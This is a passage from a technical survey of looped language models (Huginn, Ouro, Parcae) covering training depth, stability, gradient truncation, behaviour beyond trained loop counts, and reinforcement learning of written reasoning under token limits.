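Ouro passes each token through its whole stack of layers, then feeds the output back into the first layer. It has no prelude or coda, and it does not inject the input again. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Either model can make a prediction after any pass.

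*Parcae* (2026), a later model by Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, follows Huginn's layout with a different form of injection.

| | Huginn | Ouro | Parcae, main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | Four in the middle | All | The middle third |
| Input injection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loops in training | Random, mean about 32 | 8, later 4 | Random, mean 8 |
| Loops the loss scores | The last | Every one | The last |
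| Loops that receive gradients | The last 8 | All | The last 4 |

### Huginn's random depth

To choose a loop count, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* draws from a log-normal Poisson distribution:

τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − 1/8, standard deviation ½)

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

With r̄ = 32, half the draws fall below about 29, and roughly one in twenty is more than twice the mean. Every update still trains the prelude, because each of the last eight loops uses e.

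Prairie and colleagues found that the procedure used to train Huginn covers a narrower range of depths than this formula suggests. It draws only the number of loops without gradients, then adds the eight with gradients, so every training run has at least nine loops. They compared it with a procedure that draws the total directly, using small models where the mean depth and the number of loops with gradients were both eight. At those settings, Huginn's procedure has no loops left to draw, so the depth is effectively fixed. Both procedures led to almost the same loss at eight loops, but models trained by drawing the total directly had a lower loss at 4, 16 and 64.

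Huginn performs poorly with only one loop. Between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens of training, its one-loop score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 34% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. With 32 loops, its score rose from 54% to 70%, so the later training mainly improved what the loops do together.

### Ouro's fixed maximum and its exit gate

Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but saw loss spikes and oscillating gradients, which they attribute to gradients compounding over many passes. After 3 trillion tokens, they cut the maximum to four loops and kept it there for the remaining 4.7 trillion. This instability is part of the reason Ouro was trained to a depth of only four loops. They do not describe truncating backpropagation to fewer loops.

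At each loop, a small exit gate outputs a probability λ of stopping there. If the first three gates give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the chances of stopping at loops one to four are 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315, since the last loop takes whatever remains. The training loss for one token is

Σ p_t ℓ_t − βH(p), for t = 1 to 4,

where p_t is the chance of stopping at loop t, ℓ_t is the prediction loss there, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the four chances are equal. Without the entropy term, the later loops get more weight because they predict better. That extra weight trains them further, until nearly all the probability sits on the last loop.

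Zhu and colleagues then freeze the language model and train the gate alone. Its target for continuing is σ(50(I − 0.005)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and I is the drop in loss from the latest loop, or zero if the loss rose. A drop of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no drop gives 0.44. This objective covers only one loop, so a loop that only prepares an improvement two loops later counts as no gain. Short objectives caused the same kind of problem when they were used to tune learning rates. With a maximum of four loops, the mistake can do less harm.

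### Comparing the two layouts

Huginn and Ouro used different training data in different amounts, so their scores are a poor basis for comparing the designs. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained both layouts with 730 million parameters on 336 billion tokens. The Ouro version ran 28 layers four times. The Huginn version ran 8 layers, then 12 layers eight times, then 8 more, so both applied 112 layers in total.

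Moving the loop to the middle raised accuracy from 55% to 62% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 21% to 33% on the harder MATH500. Adding input injection then raised scores by 4 to 5.5 points on two programming benchmarks but lowered them by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH500. Starting from random noise gave no consistent advantage. The complete Huginn design beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks, but it also looped eight times instead of four, so we can't tell the effect of the loop's position from the effect of the extra repetitions.

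### Exploding states

Looped models often become unstable in training because the state grows with every loop. Prairie and colleagues trace much of this to the way the model combines the old state with the input. They write the update as

z_(t+1) = Az_t + Be + N(z_t, e),

where A and B are matrices and N is everything that attention and the other nonlinear parts add. If N is left out, the state can grow without limit when the spectral radius of A is above 1. A model that simply adds e to the state has A equal to the identity, so old errors never die out. Huginn's learned matrix allows A to take any value.

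In one experiment, Huginn-style models were trained at five learning rates between 0.0002 and 0.001. Without extra normalization, only the run at the lowest rate converged, and with Huginn's normalization, the runs at the two lowest rates did. Among the unnormalized models, those that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more.

Parcae makes A diagonal, with entries

exp(−Δ·e^a), where Δ is positive.

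Each entry lies between 0 and 1 whatever value training gives to a. With Δ = 0.8, for instance, a = 0 gives 0.45, a = 1 gives 0.11 and a = −2 gives 0.90. With the entries limited to this range, all five learning rates worked.

The constraint applies only to the linear part of the loop's update, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole loop converges. A 1.3-billion-parameter run was stable for 150,000 training updates and then diverged, although A and B still looked normal. One layer of the prelude had begun to produce very large outputs, which the injection passed into the loop. Normalizing the prelude's output solved the problem.

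Parcae also draws a separate loop count for every sequence in a batch, while the earlier method shares one count among many sequences. In a 100-million-parameter model, this change reduced perplexity from 36.8 to 17.2 at four loops, but only from 13.8 to 13.6 at 16 loops, the mean depth used in training.

### Scaling laws for loops

With eight loops, the 1.3-billion-parameter Parcae scored 28.4 on the Core benchmarks, compared with 25.5 for an ordinary transformer with as many parameters and the same training data. But Parcae used more computation. To test whether loops are worth that computation, Prairie and colleagues fixed the training budget for models of 140 and 370 million parameters, training on fewer tokens when they used more loops.

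The best mean number of loops grew as the 0.40 power of the compute budget, and the best number of tokens grew as the 0.78 power. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. These two factors multiply to more than ten because the prelude and coda run only once and some loops need no backward pass.

Looping gave a lower loss than using the whole budget on data, but benchmark scores were mixed at small budgets. At the smallest budget, the 140-million-parameter model scored 7.6 on Core with two loops and 7.9 without looping. At 64 times that budget, it scored 16.2 with ten loops and 15.0 without looping.

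For a finished model, the loss after T loops follows

L(T) = L_∞ + Z·exp(−zT/μ),

where μ is the mean trained depth and L_∞, Z and z are fitted numbers. Since T appears only as a fraction of μ, a model trained with a mean of 12 loops needs three times as many as one trained with 4 to get equally close to its own floor. Training with more loops lowers the floor but spreads the progress towards it over more steps. The floor L_∞ was within 0.2% on average of the loss at the trained mean, which leaves almost nothing for further loops to gain. Prairie and colleagues fitted this law to models with means from 2 to 12, run for at most 24 loops.

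### Why a short gradient can be enough

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that truncating the gradient removes little of it when the state is close to a fixed point and errors shrink quickly there. Near a fixed point, every loop has almost the same Jacobian J, so keeping only the last b loops removes a fraction J^b of the gradient when J is a single number. This fraction can be large if convergence is slow. With b = 8, it is 0.4% at J = 0.5 and 43% at J = 0.9. The 36% that Merin measured for Huginn would correspond to a J of about 0.88.

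The implicit gradient of equilibrium models also assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, but using it from the first update destabilizes training. The truncated gradient avoids this problem because, even far from a fixed point, it is the exact gradient of the loss with the state b loops earlier held constant. Each update is therefore still a gradient step on a well-defined objective.

Surprisingly, truncating the gradient can create the stability that truncation relies on. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops. Running the models for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25% when the gradient had covered all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had covered only the last two. This is probably because the full gradient can adjust the early loops to produce a state that is right only at loop five. The truncated gradient can only improve how the last two loops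 process the state they receive, as in Bansal and colleagues' training from intermediate states.

In a 400-million-parameter model trained with random depths averaging five loops, computing the gradient through at least four loops gave a perplexity within 1% of the full gradient's. This was a mild truncation, since four loops are most of an average run. Prairie and colleagues tested models averaging 20 loops and found that extending the gradient from 4 loops to 12 lowered perplexity from 12.09 to 11.86. In another test, with the gradient fixed at four loops, raising the mean depth from 8 to 32 made the model slightly worse despite the extra computation. Running many more loops than the gradient covers seems to add little.

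The models are also further from their fixed points than the theory assumes. Huang and colleagues measured how many loops two small models needed before their states nearly stopped changing. One model was trained at a fixed depth of five loops, and the other at random depths averaging five. On the text passages that settled, the first took a median of 153 loops and the second 114. About a third of the passages failed the convergence test within 1,024 loops. The case for truncation therefore rests more on the measured losses than on exact convergence.

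The same idea also speeds up reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. Huang and colleagues save the final state from generation and calculate an approximate gradient at that state instead of running the loops again. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model with six loops, this halved the time for scoring and the backward pass. Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.7%, compared with 63.2% for the full gradient. This gap is no larger than their estimate of the variation between runs.

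### Learning which depths to train

Huginn's wide distribution makes a model usable at many depths, but much of the training may go to depths that nobody uses. Huang and colleagues instead adjust the distribution during training. They start from Huginn's formula with a mean of five and keep a separate probability for each depth from 1 to 64. After each batch, they raise the probability of the depth just used if the model predicted better than its recent average, and lower it if the model predicted worse. A penalty keeps the mean near five, and an entropy term keeps the distribution broad.

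One method of saving memory shows why breadth matters. A looped model normally stores every token's keys and values from every loop. Storing only those from the last loop cuts this memory to a third at five loops, but later tokens then use these final keys and values as early as their first loop, which never happened in training. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for 1.6-billion-parameter models run for five loops.

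| Depth in training | All keys and values | Last loop only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Huginn's distribution, mean 5 | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Learned, no entropy term | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Learned, with entropy term | 50.3% | 47.9% |

Fixed-depth training gives the best score under the training conditions and the worst under the changed ones. The learned distribution with the entropy term comes close to the best score in both columns. Without that term, the distribution tends to narrow. In the 400-million-parameter model, it put 67% of the probability on depth five without the term and 38% with it.

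The gains in text prediction are smaller. With the reduced memory, the learned distribution lowered perplexity by 0.7% to 1.8% relative to Huginn's, based on one training run per setting. In the smallest model, using the final learned distribution from the start gave perplexity at least as good, so the benefit there came from the distribution's shape and not from adjusting it during training.

### Keeping the input at full strength

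Input injection adds the same vector q to the state at every loop, but the state may already point partly along q or against it. If q is (1, 0) and the carried state is (−0.6, 0.4), their sum is (0.4, 0.4), and 60% of the input has canceled out. Orthogonal injection first removes the part of the carried state that lies along q, which gives (0, 0.4) + (1, 0) = (1, 0.4). In general the layers receive

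(I − qqᵀ/‖q‖²)Az + q,

where A is Parcae's diagonal matrix. The projection never lengthens a vector, so it preserves Parcae's limit on growth.

Compared with Parcae's injection, this lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4%. At 1.6 billion parameters, perplexity fell only from 3.09 to 3.08, and accuracy fell by about one point on GSM8K and three points on a programming benchmark. The evidence for this approach is weaker than the evidence for training at varied depths.

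### Converting existing models

Training from scratch took 800 billion tokens for Huginn and 7.7 trillion for Ouro, so developers also convert ordinary pretrained models. They choose layers to repeat and continue training until those layers can process their own output. Zhu and colleagues describe one method, the Relaxed Recursive Transformer, which replaces the original layers with a shared block and adds a small separate correction for each pass. A model trained this way for K passes has no ready-made correction for pass K + 1. Prairie and colleagues cite work by Koishekenov and colleagues in which an algorithm selects the layers to loop.

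The larger Ouro model is a related case, although it began as a looped model. After the first 3 trillion tokens, Zhu and colleagues duplicated its 24 layers to make 48 and halved the loops from eight to four, so each token still passed through 192 layers. They report that the change went smoothly. The model then trained on another 4.7 trillion tokens, but these include all the later stages of ordinary training, so that total doesn't measure how much training the conversion itself needed.

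Conversion may also leave the later loops with little to do, as in the small converted model that Merin measured.

### Looping in deployed models

The public evidence on looping comes from research models. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters. In Part I of their work, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, of which each token uses 0.8 billion. On GSM8K and a reading test, it outperformed a model that used the same computation but stored four times as many parameters, and it was competitive on other benchmarks. Reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers are rumors that no primary source confirms.

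## What looped language models do past their trained depth

Most published accuracy curves for looped language models cover only loop counts used in training. Even when accuracy rises with more loops, these curves don't show what happens beyond that range, so they don't establish that the model can think for longer on demand.

### Gains inside the trained range

Huginn was trained with loop counts drawn at random around a mean of 32. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports its accuracy, in percent, on HellaSwag and MMLU at up to 32 loops. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

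| Loops | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 69.5 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn gains 16 points on ARC-Easy when it goes from 4 loops to 8, but less than half a point from 16 to 32. Accuracy levels off on every task, though later on harder ones. On GSM8K, a version of Huginn with averaged weights scored 47.2% at 64 loops, compared with 44.8% or 46% at 32 loops, depending on whether it could stop early. Even 64 loops is within the trained range, because some of the loop counts sampled during training were higher.

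Extra loops can also reduce accuracy within the trained range. Viakhirev and colleagues tested Huginn on small synthetic problems with one-token answers. On a problem that involves carrying digits, accuracy was 69% at 8 loops and zero from 32 loops on, where Huginn gave the same wrong token for every input. By the fourth loop, it could no longer copy a digit. Training at random depths lowers the average loss over ordinary text, so a model trained this way can still fail on particular tasks.

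### Ouro at five to eight loops

Ouro gives a clearer test, since most of its training used no more than four loops. Zhu and colleagues ran the finished models for up to eight loops. The "Thinking" versions were trained further to write out their reasoning before they answer. OlympiadBench contains problems from science and mathematics olympiads. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Loops | 1.4B, MMLU | 2.6B, MMLU | 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench |
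|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

Four extra loops lower multiple-choice scores by only two or three points, though the larger model's HellaSwag score barely changes. Written reasoning declines more. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger Thinking model's score fell from 50.3% at four loops to 24.3% at eight.

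One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single prediction, while a written solution needs thousands, all made with the extra loops. If each of 5,000 tokens had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the solution, about 39% of solutions would fail.

This does not explain why the larger model falls so much further than the smaller one, but their training histories may. The smaller model normally ran eight loops at an earlier stage of training, while the larger model's doubled stack had never run more than four times. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

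Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks shows the same decline. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.5% at two loops, 67.4% at four (its usual depth) and 55.1% at eight. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised the average at four loops to 70.5% but lowered it at eight to 53.0%.

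Zhu and colleagues also asked Ouro whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after two loops matched those after four on 361 of 1,000 pairs, so loops three and four reversed most of them. From the fourth loop on, neighboring loops agreed almost completely. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the answer converges to a fixed point, or that the model never learned to reason further past loop four. But a change of 1% or 2% per loop is easy to miss when comparing neighboring loops and can still add up over four loops.

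### Harmful replies

One measure, the harmfulness of Ouro's replies, kept improving past loop four. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set, and another language model, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Harmfulness fell as the loop count rose, including from five loops to eight. With four loops, the smaller Thinking model gave the most harmful kind of reply to about three requests (0.9%), and the larger one to about one (0.3%).

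Zhu and colleagues interpret this as improved safety alignment, but a reply can also get a low score because it is confused or useless, and the same models were losing accuracy at these depths. The internal states of the 1.4-billion-parameter model are better evidence. As the loops increased, the states for 100 harmful questions moved further from those for 100 harmless questions, all of which began with "How to", and the harmful replies came mostly from questions near the boundary between the two groups. Showing that extra loops make the model safer would also require checking that it still answers harmless requests well at eight loops.

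### Where the normalization sits

Yang and colleagues trained small looped models from scratch to add two 4-digit numbers, to find out why looped models fail at greater depths. Each model repeated a single transformer layer four times and was trained on 100,000 random sums. They tried three kinds of normalization in four positions. The position determined how the model failed, while the kind made almost no difference.

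*Normalization inside the residual branch* gives the update x + f(norm(x)). The layer is applied to a rescaled copy of the state, and its output is added to the original. Nothing limits the sum, so the state keeps growing. These models stayed accurate for a few loops beyond the fourth, and then accuracy collapsed as the state moved far from the states the output layer was trained on.

Normalization outside the branch computes norm(x + f(x)), which keeps the state bounded. But models with this design stayed accurate for even fewer iterations, because the state settled at a value that gave wrong answers.

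A toy example shows how both can happen. Let the state start at (1, 0), where the 1 carries information about the input, and let every loop add (0, 0.5). Without rescaling, the state is (1, 2) after four loops and (1, 10) after twenty. The information remains, but the state is 4.5 times as long as the four-loop state the output layer was trained on. If each loop rescales the sum to length 1, the state is (0.34, 0.94) after four loops and almost exactly (0, 1) after twenty, so it is nearly the same whatever the first component was at the start. A real layer's update depends on the state, so it need not erase the input this way.

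Yang and colleagues then tried several common remedies:

- *Extra layers before and after the loop*, as in Huginn, slowed the collapse slightly.
- *A penalty on the change between neighboring states* had almost no effect, and adding it to random loop counts gave worse results than random loop counts alone.
- *Random loop counts in training* helped most. With normalization inside the branch, accuracy lasted far beyond the sampled range, although the state still drifted. With normalization outside it, training became unstable, and some models never learned to add.

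### STARS

Their own remedy, STARS, combines random loop counts with a penalty on the Jacobian. The aim is a spectral radius below 1. Power iteration can estimate the spectral radius by applying the power method to J. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector v by J and rescales it to length 1, and the length of Jv approaches the spectral radius. STARS does only one step:

1. Draw a loop count t and run the model for t loops.
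2. Draw a random vector v of length 1 and calculate Jv, where J is the Jacobian of one more loop from the current state.
3. Minimize 0.9 times the prediction loss plus 0.1 times ‖Jv‖².

With a single step, v is still random when the algorithm measures the penalty. If J has 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ‖Jv‖² averages 0.53, while the squared spectral radius is 0.81. In general, the average is the squared Frobenius norm of J divided by the number of components in v. Up to a constant factor, this is the penalty used for equilibrium models. Yang and colleagues reject that penalty as too restrictive, but their one-step version comes close to it.

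One step can also miss the instability that STARS is meant to prevent. A diagonal Jacobian with one entry of 1.5 and 999 entries of 0.5 is unstable, yet ‖Jv‖² averages 0.252, only slightly above the 0.25 it would average if all the entries were 0.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that single estimates are noisy but expect them to move training in the right direction over many batches. Their results show that the penalty helps, but not that it works by controlling the spectral radius.

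With STARS, accuracy on 4-digit addition was 100% at every loop count tested, and the states converged to a fixed point. Each digit of the answer has only ten possible values, so a finite set of fixed points may be enough to represent them. This could reconcile the result with Anil and colleagues' argument about input injection, which might seem to rule it out because the block receives the numbers only as its starting state. Doubling the weight of the penalty to 0.2 made it hard for the model to learn addition.

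Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro with STARS on 400,000 mathematics problems. The resulting model averaged 66.9% on the five benchmarks at two loops, 74.2% at four and 65.6% at eight. It lost 8.6 points between four loops and eight, while the original Ouro lost 12.3 and a version with ordinary fine-tuning lost 17.5. One benchmark, AMC23, has only 40 questions but counts as much as the others in the average. Without it, the losses are 6.4, 12.9 and 15.6 points respectively.

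STARS sampled up to 16 loops in training, with a median of about 5.5, and roughly one draw in six was above eight. The remaining decline at eight loops is therefore not really a failure to extrapolate, because the model had trained at that depth. Eight loops also did slightly worse than two, despite using four times the computation in the looped layers. Four loops may still have worked best because fine-tuning made only one pass through its data, which is very little compared with the trillions of tokens that Ouro had already processed at four loops.

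Random loop counts and the Jacobian penalty each delayed the decline when used alone, and combining them generally worked best. Training with both took about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain at four loops.

### Stable training at a single depth

A model can train stably at many loops and still work properly at only one depth. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* feeds each loop's output to every layer of the next loop, not just the first layer. Each layer uses that output as its attention query, which selects what to read, and takes the keys and values from the current loop. Every loop also starts by taking in the token embeddings again. With 318 million parameters, an ordinary looped transformer broke down when trained with nine loops, while the paper's version trained stably with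 twelve.

The paper tested four of the redesigned models, trained with 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops, at 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops. Each did best at its own trained depth, and the nine-loop model's accuracy dropped severely at twelve. Accuracy generally rose as the nine-loop and twelve-loop models approached their trained depth, so a curve that stopped there would look like successful test-time scaling. The six-loop model partly recovered at higher loop counts but never matched its accuracy at six loops. The paper calls this computation specialized to a depth. The comparison used one model per trained depth and no repeated seeds.

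*Solve the Loop* (2026) claims that changing the loop count after training degrades performance, because the model then runs a different computation from the one it trained on. This fits models with a fixed loop count, but it is too broad for Huginn, which trained on many loop counts, and for small models that can follow longer chains of facts when they run for more loops.

### Longer chains of facts

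Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers on made-up facts of this sort, with 200 entities and 10 relations giving 2,000 facts to memorize. The model was given a starting entity and a list of relations, and had to name the last entity without writing down the ones in between.

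Training began with short chains and added a hop whenever accuracy on held-out chains reached 95%. A model trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. Neither could go much further at its trained loop count, but with more loops the six-loop model reached 17 hops and the eight-loop model reached 24. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

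The eight-loop model had also trained on longer chains, which might explain its advantage. Kohli and colleagues therefore retrained all the models on chains of at most 12 hops. With extra loops, the six-loop model then reached 14 hops, while the eight-loop model and a model whose loop count varied at random between two and eight both reached 19. Without the 12-hop limit, the random-depth model handled much longer chains than the eight-loop model, mainly because it could learn longer chains during training.

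The random-depth model stopped improving at about 15 loops, nearly twice its maximum in training. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the correct entity's score and that of its strongest competitor. As the loops continued, this margin rose to a peak and then shrank, for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so their answers were the first at risk of becoming wrong. The margin shrank more slowly in the random-depth model. Input injection did not prevent the decline, even though it had been essential in the maze and bit-string experiments.

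The outcome also depended on the initial weights. The main experiments initialized each block to copy its input exactly, so looping changed nothing before training. With ordinary random initial weights, five training runs of a five-loop model gave very different results. With more loops, one stayed accurate but did not improve, one improved without later declining, and three improved by varying amounts and then got worse. This variation would be expected if many update rules fit the training data equally well and differ only in how they behave past the trained number of loops.

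An earlier version of the experiment seemed far more successful, because models trained on chains of up to 40 hops performed well at 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced individual internal states with states from other examples and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In that dataset, many starting points led to the same final entity, so the model could guess the answer without following the chain. They removed the shortcut by making each relation a one-to-one mapping. Accuracy on longer problems is therefore weak evidence of longer reasoning unless the task rules out such guesses.

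### What differs between the cases

In the chain task, each extra hop requires another lookup of the same kind, so a loop that has learned to do lookups can be run again to do the next one. Most benchmark questions don't require a series of similar lookups. An MMLU question may need a fact that the model either retrieves in the first few loops or never learned. This helps explain why extra loops improve results on some tasks and not on others, but not why they make results worse.

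Whether extra loops do harm depends on how far the state still has to move. Let δ_t be the distance the state moves at loop t, and let the margin μ be the distance within which every state gives the same answer as the current one. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that if all the remaining δ_t add up to less than μ, no number of further loops can change the answer. For example, if the next movement is 0.1 and each later one is 20% smaller than the last, they add up to 0.5, so a margin just over 0.5 is enough. If the state instead moves by 0.01 every loop, the same margin lasts for 50 loops, after which the answer can change, though it looks stable until then. A slow drift like this would fit Ouro, whose neighboring loops nearly always agree while its accuracy declines.

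Their experiments on small networks support the distinction. Of 164 runs that had learned their task, 17 had states that clearly settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy when run for up to 128 steps. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 30% of the runs whose states neither settled nor clearly diverged, and in 22% of those whose states diverged.

It is less clear whether Huginn settles. Geiping and colleagues tracked individual tokens and saw many of them converge, while others circled or drifted in one direction. However, they measured how far the state at each loop was from the state at loop 128, and that distance must reach zero at loop 128 even if the state would have kept moving. Viakhirev and colleagues estimated how fast small disturbances grow or shrink, and found that none of 2,585 tokens settled. On average, a disturbance neither grew nor shrank.

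Settling is useful only if the network settles on the right answer, which depends on training. Penalizing the last movement of a small recurrent network raised its accuracy on sums with longer carries from 12% to 88% and removed the decline at greater depths. Yang and colleagues tried a similar penalty on addition, but it had almost no effect. One difference is that the first network received the sum again at every step, while the second received it only at the start. The first experiment also tested harder sums than those in training, so extra steps could help.

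The number of loops the gradient passes through during training can also affect results. When Prairie and colleagues extended the gradient through more loops in their 20-loop models, results improved near the trained depth and at 1 and 64 loops. When the gradient passed through only the last four loops, raising the mean training depth above eight made results worse at both low and high test depths.

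Training can also prevent the harm from extra loops without producing any gain. Viakhirev and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Huginn and trained them to bring its states at 16 to 128 loops closer to its state at loop 8. This training needed no correct answers. At 128 loops, accuracy rose from zero to 100% at copying digits and from zero to 51% at repeating letters, although neither task was in the training data. But the adapted model only preserves what Huginn could already do at loop 8. None of their attempts enabled the model to solve a task that required following a chain of pointers, at any depth.

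## Written reasoning trained under a token limit

Looped language models do their extra computation inside the network, but language models now do most of their extra computation by writing text. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Developers train this behavior with reinforcement learning and limit the length of each attempt.

### How the limit affects the reward

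For each training problem, the model writes several attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, and 0 if the answer is wrong or the attempt reaches the token limit without one. In GRPO, a widely used method, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in those with a negative advantage less likely.

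Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. An attempt that would have reached the right answer 500 tokens after the limit gets the same −0.58 as one that would never have reached it.

A limit can therefore favor the worse habit. Suppose quick answers are right 40% of the time and checking every step raises this to 70%, but half of the careful attempts need more than 4,000 tokens. With a limit of 4,000, careful attempts score only 35%, so training favors quick answers. This is true bias, as in the graph network, because the better habit scores lower at the cut-off.

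Developers accept this because long attempts take a lot of computation. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows roughly with the square of the length. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that 32,000 tokens was the longest output they could reliably use for reinforcement learning.

### Where the comparison with loops holds

A language model also repeats one step with the same weights when it writes. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and each step adds a token. As with a puzzle solver trained for K iterations, the score does not depend on what would have happened after the cut-off. The reward affects every token in the attempt, including the earliest, so the gradient is not the source of difficulty here.

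The comparison with looped networks fails because written reasoning keeps adding text. A looped network has to fit everything into a state of fixed size, and the Tiny Recursive Model sometimes overwrote correct Sudoku digits. A correct result in a written solution stays in the context, and the model can later check it, revise it or start again. Each token also changes what the next step reads, so the process usually has no fixed point to settle into. The run ends when the model outputs an end marker.

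The end marker also changes what happens past the trained length. Wu, Qu and colleagues describe two failures. The model may stop at its usual length however many tokens it is allowed, or it may continue into contexts unlike those in training, where its text often becomes repetitive. As an example of the first, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 accepts up to 262,144 tokens, but 99% of its attempts at problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, ended within 16,000. Developers rarely publish their training limits, so the researchers use this length as an estimate of the limit. If accuracy is flat beyond that point, the reason may be that the model stopped writing.

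### Learning to explore

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training limits. Accuracy hardly improved between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They argue that larger token budgets help only if the model has learned to explore by trying an approach, checking it and trying another.

Their simplest analysis of this assumes that each guess fails with probability p and that the model always recognizes a correct guess. The chance that k independent guesses all fail is then p^k. With p = 0.9, that is 59% for five guesses and 12% for twenty. A tight token limit leaves no room for more guesses, so training can only make each guess more likely to be correct. Even with a looser limit, extra guesses help little if the model can't tell good guesses from bad ones.

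Experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fit this account. In the Countdown game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it is better at checking an equation than at finding one. Models trained with limits of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times those limits. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model rarely checked its work, 16 times the tokens improved accuracy by 2% at most. Larger token budgets also helped on multiplication when the model was fine-tuned on solutions that contained checks before reinforcement learning.

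When an attempt ends with a wrong answer, the update makes that ending less likely and shifts some of the probability to continuing with another check. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from failed attempts, attempts stopped getting longer and the model benefited less from a larger budget. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions lacks this signal and trains the model to stop at the lengths in its training data.

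A training limit of 8,000 tokens worked better overall than 4,000 or 16,000. The model trained on easy mathematics problems with a 4,000-token limit outperformed the others when tested at 4,000 tokens, but raising its test limit from 8,000 to 32,000 did not improve its results. This resembles the short-horizon bias of tuned learning rates. A limit of 16,000 made training harder because gradients from long attempts are noisy, and the resulting model did worse at 16,000 tokens than the one trained at 8,000.

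Setlur and colleagues therefore raise the token limit and the difficulty of the problems together. They train on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000. For each limit, they choose the smallest budget at which doubling the tokens would improve performance by no more than a fifth. Training this way raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025.

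The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its final training limit. The accuracy gains also include what it learned within the limit, so they do not measure the value of the extra tokens alone. At the end of the first stage, raising the budget beyond the 8,000-token limit improved performance by more than 10%, which is more direct evidence of that value.

### Rewarding progress before the answer

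A reward for the final answer treats every part of a successful attempt alike, including detours. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, treat each problem as a small learning task, in which earlier parts of the text help the model do better later. They divide the reasoning into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After an episode, they can tell the model that time is up and measure how often its immediate answer is right. The progress made by episode z_j is

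J(c, z_j) − J(c),

where c is the problem and the text before the episode, and J is the chance of a right answer if reasoning stops there. If that chance starts at 20% and is 50%, 50% and 40% after three episodes, their progress is 0.3, 0 and −0.1. Training adds this progress to the reward for the final answer.

The aim is to make the model useful at any token budget. Cumulative regret measures how far the model falls short of this by adding up, over the episodes, the gap between the best achievable accuracy and J. Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so the method rewards progress instead. Rewarding progress means scoring the reasoning at several stopping points, much as Ouro's training loss scores every loop.

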